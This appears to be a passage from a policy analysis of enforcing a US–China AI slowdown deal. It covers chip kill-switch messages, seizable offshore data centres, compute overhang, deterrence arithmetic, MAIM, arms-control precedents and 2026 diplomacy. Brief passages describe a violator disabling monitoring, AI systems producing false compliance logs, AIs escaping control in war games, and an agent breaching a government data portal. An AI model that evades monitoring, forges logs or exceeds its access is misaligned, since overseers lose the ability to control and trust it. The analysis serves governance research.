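Inspectors can report a violation, but another government has to decide what to do about it. Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, under which the United States and China could each destroy or switch off the data centres the other had built since the deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this arrangement, though with more risk. He regards the arrangement as a fail-safe in case one side cheats, stops publishing its research, or goes to war over something else, such as Taiwan.

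### How each side could destroy the other's data centres

The plan combines an electronic method with a physical one. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Each message would have to expire, or an operator could reuse an old one. If messages lasted a day, a violator could keep computing for up to a day after its rival stopped sending them, but if they lasted only a minute, every brief connection fault would shut down a data centre.

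The physical method is deliberately crude because governments might suspect that someone could hack the chips. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably destroy the chips first to prevent their capture. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo contrasts this with Chinese missiles hitting data centres outside Washington, which could start a world war. He thinks frightened governments might fire such missiles anyway, so he wants to give them a less dangerous option.

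Canada or Mongolia might refuse to host the data centres, but Kokotajlo expects other countries would volunteer. A host could also seize the data centres on its territory, which would give it influence over both powers, and it might demand inspection rights or part-ownership. He admits that arguments over who may destroy what could prevent a deal.

Each country would start the new race with roughly the compute it had before the deal, out of its rival's reach, and with everything it had learned since. If algorithms had become 1.5 times as efficient each year for a decade, the old chips could do about 58 times as much as when the governments signed.

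### What would happen if the chips survived

Plan A needs this protection because of its compute overhang. Davidson's figures for Forethought are a 100-fold increase in compute by 2033 and a 10,000-fold increase by 2040. They come from growth rates in a supplement to the plan, which has compute growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040.

According to Davidson, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, two tenfold increases would make it 25 times faster (5²), and four would make it 625 times faster (5⁴), which Davidson rounds to 600. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times faster for each tenfold increase. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips.

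| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length at 5× per tenfold increase | Length at 3× per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe because, as a commenter on the Forethought critique points out, some steps take time however many chips a project has. More compute lets researchers run more week-long experiments at once, but they still have to wait a week for the results. If 5 per cent of the original year consisted of such steps, the explosion would take at least 18 days, which would still leave governments far less time than a year.

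Supporters of Plan A can't dismiss the overhang by assuming that compute hardly matters, because their case against hidden projects depends on the same estimate of how much compute speeds up research. If research speeds up fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute, a hidden project with 1/200 as much compute as the rest of the world would need about 41 years to do one year of the world's research. If it speeds up threefold, the project would need between 12 and 13 years. The higher estimate makes hidden projects slower, but it also means that surplus chips would speed up a race more.

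How much the overhang adds to the danger depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion. Plan A would then remove that obstacle, and the risk could rise greatly if the deal collapsed. The overhang also increases the number of companies and countries that could start an explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

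### Noticing and acting in time

A government that took several days to notice a violation in 2033 would lose much of the 15 days in Davidson's estimate. He expects a competent violator to disable the monitoring, then begin in secret, copying its weights and methods to other sites as it went. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival found out. Even if the rival destroyed the violator's data centres, the violator could restart from the copies with a large lead.

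Plan A's public logs should expose a violation much sooner, and a sudden stop in the logs would also be a warning. Convincing false logs would be much harder to deal with, and by the mid-2030s a violator could have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for ways to produce them. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere make their models refuse to help with this. But people strengthening the monitoring also need to look for its weaknesses, so the models would have to distinguish them from violators.

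A government that decided to act could immediately stop sending messages to the violator's chips. If the violator had already removed the part of the chips that checks for them, the government would have to use soldiers or missiles instead. The violator might also disrupt the other side's military operations and fly in troops to protect the data centres. To prevent this, Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. Mongolia has some advantage here because it borders only China and Russia, so American troops would have difficulty reaching it without permission from one of them.

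A third frontier power would complicate enforcement. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might instead work together on an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

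### Whether the other side would go through with it

Suppose the United States breaks the deal. China can punish it and lose its own new data centres in return, or keep them and join the race. Kokotajlo says a government should accept the cost of punishing only to stop something even worse. As an inequality, punishing is rational for China if

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *C*

Here *p*₁ is the chance of disaster if China doesn't punish, *p*₂ is the chance if it does, *L* is the loss a disaster would cause, and *C* is the loss from punishing, including the risk of war. If *C* is a third of *L*, punishing has to reduce the chance of disaster by more than 33 percentage points. A reduction from 50 to 10 per cent would be enough. But if the United States had already copied its best model elsewhere, so that punishing reduced the chance only to 35 per cent, China would do better not to punish.

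Doubt about the evidence makes punishment even harder to justify. If China were only half sure that a violation had taken place, the expected reduction would be 20 percentage points rather than the full 40 (from 50 to 10 per cent), which isn't enough.

Punishing a violation would also do more economic damage over time, because more of the economy would run on AI. Destroying the data centres would not be enough if the chip factories survived. At Plan A's mid-range growth rate for the late 2030s, those factories could replace more than a third of the world's compute within a year. The plan therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival could also destroy, and Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects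 far stronger pressure against this.

China would have another reason to hesitate, because destroying both sides' new data centres in 2040 would cut its compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth. A Chinese leader who mainly feared American domination might therefore think that punishing the United States would make that domination more likely. Punishment would make sense mainly to a leader who feared that the AI would escape control. If China cheated, the same destruction would increase the American advantage, so the threat is more believable against China than against the United States.

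The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would strike back. But Davidson points out that this logic works against Plan A, because fear of retaliation would also stop a government from destroying a violator's data centres, which is how the deal is supposed to be enforced. A country already under nuclear attack also has less to lose by retaliating than China would, since China would still have its whole economy when making that choice.

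Nuclear powers also get a clearer warning of an attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar stations can detect missiles in flight, and both sides know it. The warning of a dangerous step in AI research would be more like the judgment of a panel of experts who often disagree.

America's Cold War promise to defend Western Europe is a closer comparison. The United States said it might use nuclear weapons if Soviet troops invaded, even though the Soviet Union could retaliate by destroying American cities. Nobody could be sure that a president would carry out the threat, but the possibility may have been enough to deter an invasion.

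Plan A's threat of punishment doesn't have to be certain to deter a violation. If *q* is the chance of punishment, *G* the violator's gain if it goes unpunished and *D* its loss if it is punished, a violator can expect to lose by breaking the deal when *q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. If superintelligence would be worth three times what the violator stood to lose, *q* would have to be above 75 per cent. Suppose punishment required detection, destruction and a decision to punish, each 90 per cent likely. The chance of all three would be 73 per cent, just below the threshold. If the decision were only 50 per cent likely, the overall chance would fall to about 40 per cent.

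### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous but considers this useful because it would keep governments from threatening to destroy data centres in every tariff dispute.

That restraint depends on both sides having about the same amount to lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a country whose economy depended less on AI might wreck everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. Governments might also worry about an unstable leader on the other side. Either fear could stop them from signing.

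Kokotajlo also concedes that someone might test the threat and go unpunished. He imagines that, after several years of real progress in alignment, a new American president favours AI. Some companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and the president lets them start. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine, so they don't destroy the data centres. If the companies are wrong, the result could be a catastrophe.

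He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because people would have had years to study the systems and criticise the safety arguments. He adds that other governments would destroy the data centres after all if they believed the United States was about to conquer the world.

This is a good answer when governments hold back because the danger really is small, but it is weaker against Davidson, who thinks a government might see the danger clearly and still hold back because punishment would come too late or cost too much.

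The AI Futures Project's war games provide a little evidence about political will. In some of the roughly 100 games, the American and Chinese players agreed to unplug their data centres, often after an AI had escaped, but usually too late. The players risked nothing, so the games can't show what real leaders would do with most of their economy at stake. But the games do suggest that a visible disaster may be needed to persuade governments to act.

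### Making the threat more believable, or less necessary

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. A violator could then no longer count on its rival being too afraid to attack. But an error would be catastrophic. A system with a 1 per cent chance each year of attacking because of a false alarm would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of doing so within ten years.

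A temporary shutdown might be a better first response. If chips could restart when the messages resumed, China could switch off American data centres for a week while inspectors investigated. The United States would probably do the same to China, but both would lose a week of computing instead of everything they had built. The smaller loss makes the threat easier to believe, though a shutdown would fail against a violator that had secretly disabled the checks on its chips.

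Davidson's own version of the plan, which limits new data centres and chip factories first, would largely avoid the problem. If that deal collapsed, a country would need almost three years to multiply its compute by 100, even at the fastest growth rate in Plan A. Other governments would have time to react, and preserving that time would not require destroying an economy.

He argues that this order also keeps more options open. If governments find that they can't trust new kinds of AI, they can build more data centres and return to Plan A's method. If they start by building data centres and then find that nobody can reliably monitor or destroy them, they will have to dismantle some of the most valuable property in the world.

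The argument is convincing about hardware, but progress in algorithms is even harder to undo. The choice between the two versions therefore still depends on whether governments would destroy the chips.

### Sanctions, protective actions and sabotage

Most international agreements rely on milder penalties. Other countries could refuse to sell a violator chips or chipmaking equipment, restrict its trade and freeze its assets. These measures could work against slow violations, such as turning away inspectors or secretly stockpiling chips. They would do little against a violator that already had enough chips and needed only a few weeks. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, but Iran didn't accept the comprehensive limits of the nuclear deal until 2015. By then it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

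The MIRI draft therefore allows stronger protective actions as a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. If a state still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, members could sabotage its work, seize its chips or attack its facilities. Since the draft forbids building up compute for frontier training, a member could punish another without sacrificing a huge AI economy of its own. But the violator's data centres might be on its own territory, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a war.

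*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that the great powers already face this threat from one another.

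Mowshowitz describes Plan A's arrangement as a version of MAIM. Under MAIM, a country that successfully sabotaged a rival could keep its own data centres, at least until the rival retaliated, so it might lose less by punishing a violation and its threat might be more believable. Under Plan A the punisher would lose more, but the plan tries to reduce the risk of war by moving the targets to other countries.

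The main weakness of MAIM is that a state would have to rely on spies to learn how close its rival was to superintelligence. Without inspectors, it might attack an ordinary project or miss a dangerous one. States also haven't agreed on what separates an aggressive bid for dominance from the normal work of a leading AI company. Rivals could keep improving their systems to just below the level they thought would provoke an attack, and MAIM gives them no extra time to solve alignment.

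Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights, spread its training over several sites and repair the damage. Attacks can also drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. A secret AI project would be harder to monitor, though a big data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

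### What governments did when treaties failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but it did not file a formal complaint with the Security Council or resume making biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Russia then agreed to visits by American and British experts, but these ended within a few years.

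New START gave the United States and Russia much better information about each other's nuclear forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding the kinds of information Russia had stopped providing. That penalty had few drawbacks and kept the dispute from escalating, but it didn't bring the inspectors back before the treaty expired in February 2026.

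An agreement can also fail because a government that was supposed to enforce it leaves. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions. Iran started to exceed the limits in 2019.

Patient pressure sometimes ends a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The six-year dispute was tolerable because the radar wasn't growing more powerful in the meantime, as an AI system developed in violation of a pause could.

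The Iran deal also had a penalty called snapback. Once a party to the deal formally complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany didn't start this process until August 2025, six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits and two months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

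Plan A's "continue" messages work in a similar way, because the chips stop unless the rival keeps sending them. A government would not need to launch an attack or win a vote to punish a violation. But the three European governments waited six years to act even though they had little trade with Iran left to lose, and a government that stopped the messages would have to expect its own data centres to be shut down soon afterwards.

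## Whether the United States and China would agree

Both governments say that people must stay in control of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about its dangers. Neither has offered to slow its own developers. A deal would need each side to want a slowdown and to believe that the other would keep to it. Most work on verification addresses the lack of trust, but the US government also does not want a slowdown.

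### What Washington wants

President Trump treats AI as a race the United States is winning. On 26 September, the day after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", although in November he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's.

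He expressed both attitudes at a press conference on 20 November. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he was open to joint safeguards with China but added, "Whoever wins SI wins." He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. This policy alone would rule out Plan A's physical method of enforcement, which relies on those companies building in Mongolia.

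Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year of Plan A's deal, so his successor's views may matter more. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests in 1999 but approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can easily leave it, as Trump left the Iran deal. Both houses of Congress could instead approve the deal by ordinary law, as they did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers.

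Congress has not limited frontier development, though some members want to. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Many more legislators object to having no rules at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is weak evidence of support for a pause, because a senator can support state rules on chatbots without supporting a treaty with China.

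The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Even Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause, however, so a president who wanted one could not count on any leading laboratory to campaign for it.

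### What Beijing wants

China's public statements are more supportive of joint rules. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

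These proposals are mainly about common standards and wider access to AI. They don't include a ceiling on capability or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. They also favour the kind of global body that Trump rejects, whereas Plan A would start with a bargain between two governments.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China has reason to accept such a bargain. China is behind, so an enforced tie is better for it than a race it will probably lose. Its leaders also worry about rapid social disruption and AI that nobody controls.

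That argument works only if the deal leaves the two countries roughly tied. If both simply stopped, the United States would keep most of the world's AI compute and a lead of several months. Stalin faced a similar offer in 1946 and chose to catch up. Plan A tries to offset the American advantage by publishing American algorithms, but a halt that kept research secret would give China no such compensation.

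China may also think it can still win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But he says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. China would have less reason to turn down good chips if it expected to sign a freeze soon.

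Much of China's AI policy promotes use of the technology. A State Council plan from August 2025 sets targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Companies could pursue those targets with existing models, so a limit on training but not inference might harm China less than it would harm the American laboratories, whose investors are paying for better models.

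Chip controls remain a serious obstacle. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The United States sees the controls as a way to keep its lead, but China sees them as evidence that Washington wants to hold it back, and might see a proposal to limit compute the same way.

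### What the dialogue covers

The two governments announced their AI dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue within their existing trade talks and had already held a first session. Both governments said it includes discussions of AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

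The United States and China differed on the name of their dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said they had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Trump uses the term for all AI, so the difference is less important than it looks, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" isn't a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence.

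Bessent has mentioned possible topics such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could eventually help them agree on tests for a capability ceiling, although governments can exchange testing methods and still race.

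Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. He said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, so the two sides have no agreed text on what counts as major or how involved a person must be. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had set the next formal session of their AI dialogue for 27 November.

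Even the incident channel needs more work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold. He suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. But governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about an attack that the company responsible hasn't yet noticed, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face.

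The United States and the Soviet Union took 24 years to go from a hotline to on-site inspections. They agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they first limited their long-range missiles, relying on satellites to check compliance, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that let inspectors into each other's missile bases. Plan A would have the United States and China go from a hotline to inspections in about three years. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can bear.

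### The bargaining game

A simple game shows when verification could make a deal possible. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth 0, and an AI disaster is worth −10 to each country. A joint slowdown is worth 6 to each. Any race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If both countries race, they are equally likely to win, so each can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster, so it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, while the country that slowed down can expect −1.

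| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | US 6, China 6 | US −1, China 8 |
| **United States races** | US 8, China −1 | US 3.5, China 3.5 |

Without verification, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 3.5 instead of the 6 they would get if both kept the deal. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 3.5*d* + 8(1 − *d*) on average, which is less than 6 if *d* is above 44 per cent. Fairly modest inspections can therefore make it rational for both countries to keep the deal.

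The two countries still need some trust, because racing remains the safer choice if each expects the other to cheat from the first day. In this game, a country should slow down only if it thinks the other's chance of keeping its word is above 1.8 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that cheating is detected. That means being more than 18 per cent confident if the chance of detection is 90 per cent, and more than 90 per cent confident if it is 50 per cent.

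The result changes if one side is ahead. If the United States has a 75 per cent chance of winning an open race, the race is worth 5.75 to the United States and 1.25 to China. Getting caught cheating would hardly hurt the United States, because it would return to a race that it expected to win. China would have to detect American cheating 89 per cent of the time to deter it, while the United States would need to detect Chinese cheating only 30 per cent of the time. The harder problem in this version is to convince China that the United States would not cheat, although American politicians worry mostly about Chinese cheating.

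Verification can't help if a government prefers the race to the deal. If American leaders put the risk of disaster at 5 per cent, an open race is worth about 6.6 to them, and even perfect inspections would not make them choose an equal slowdown worth 6. They might choose a deal that preserved some of their lead, but that would be worth less to China. The next table shows how different terms affect who needs persuading:

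| What the deal preserves | Worth to the US | Worth to China | What has to be true for both to prefer it to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal positions | 6 | 6 | The US puts the risk of disaster above 8.6% |
| Part of the American lead | 7 | 4 | The US puts the risk above 2.9% |
| The whole American lead | 8 | 2 | China puts the risk above 4% |

Plan A is closest to the middle row, since the United States would share its algorithms but keep part of its lead in compute. The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little. Inspectors can only tell each side what the other is doing, so if Trump or his successor thinks losing to China is the main danger, evidence about the risk of AI itself will do more to bring about a deal than better network taps.

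The game also assumes that inspectors catch cheating in time. Late in Plan A, when an intelligence explosion might take only weeks, the same inspections would give a lower *d*, and a deal that had been stable for years could become unstable.

### What voters have said they want

American polls show broad support for caution, including three that present the choice in different ways. Gallup conducted the first with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. YouGov conducted the second for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The Future of Life Institute sponsored the third.

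| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |

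Gallup's question is the most useful because it mentions a drawback. But many people may not see slower AI as a drawback, especially if they fear for their jobs. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, the publication of American companies' methods or a fall in their retirement savings. If 80 per cent supported a slowdown in principle, and two of these conditions each drove away a quarter of the remaining supporters, support would fall to 45 per cent.

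The polls also came before the Hugging Face attack and the industry's own warnings in 2026. Those events may have made people more willing to accept sacrifices, but polls taken earlier can't show that. A politician also can't tell from a large majority how many people would change their vote over the issue.

Chinese public opinion seems to put less pressure on the government to slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample was online and more urban and educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so they could probably sign a deal without public demand for one.

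### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This could make China more confident that the United States prefers a slowdown to the race, because a government that expected to win safely would have little reason to restrain its own companies.

A deal would require many of the first steps anyway. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recommends policies including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. A duty to report incidents would also make the hotline more useful. None of these would slow American companies much, so the United States would lose little if China refused to follow.

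A limit on research compute is riskier. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months, and Kokotajlo guesses that his proposed 80/20 split of compute between serving customers and research would slow progress by a quarter to a half. If China kept its present pace, it would catch up in 16 to 32 months. If China slowed by half as much as the United States, because it copies many American advances, the lead would last twice as long. Either way, the United States would have limited time to get China to join before losing its lead.

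The history of arms control supports both sides. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which signed the convention against them in 1972 while secretly expanding its programme. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, but they could not detect work inside a closed laboratory.

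AI training is somewhere between the two, since satellites can see a large data centre but not what it computes. Congress could therefore pass the reporting and tracking rules without conditions, but make the limit on research compute expire unless China accepted a similar limit and inspections by a set date. This would keep some bargaining power, but if the date were too close, Chinese negotiators might wait for the American limit to lapse.

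### Share prices and crises

A president who wanted a deal would also have to withstand the stock market's reaction. Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown, and investors wouldn't know how much development the governments would allow afterwards. Suppose companies that depend on AI make up a third of the market and would lose 60 per cent of their value if governments destroyed all AI compute. The whole market would then lose 20 per cent. If investors saw a 30 per cent chance that the temporary shutdown would end that way, that fear alone would lower the market by 6 per cent on the announcement. A 15 per cent chance would lower it by 3 per cent.

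Supporters of a pause disagree about which of those probabilities is more accurate. One supporter expects the first crash under Plan A to be 30 to 50 per cent as large as under a plan to dismantle the whole supply chain, which would make the two plans about equally hard to start. Another thinks investors would also see a good chance that the governments would soon lift the pause.

A fall in share prices can quickly change a president's mind. In April 2025 American shares fell by about 12 per cent in the four trading days after Trump announced new tariffs, and the next day he suspended most of the increases for 90 days. Around six in ten American adults own shares, many through retirement accounts, so the losses from an AI pause would affect many people outside Silicon Valley.

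Governments could reduce the economic harm of a pause by promising from the start that companies could keep selling existing models. Model developers might be more profitable for a while, since they would spend less on training. Chipmakers and data centre builders would lose that revenue and would have good reason to oppose the deal. A pause would be easier to announce after an AI boom had collapsed, because investors would have less to lose.

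Astral Codex Ten expects these obstacles to be overcome only in an emergency, and cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens during crises, when people turn to whichever plan is ready. The events of 2026 partly support this. After the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China set up their first channel for AI incidents. But the attack did not persuade either government to limit development, so Plan A would probably require a much worse event.

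A serious AI incident might push the two countries toward agreement, but it might also speed up the race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States responded by spending more on missiles and space. The Cuban missile crisis five years later led to the hotline and the nuclear test ban because both governments feared the same danger. An AI that escaped and damaged both countries might have a similar effect. A Chinese model that overtook the best American one would probably have the opposite effect, as would a cyberattack that each side blamed on the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. In the first hours of a crisis, the victim may not be able to tell which has happened, and a call from the other government might keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack.
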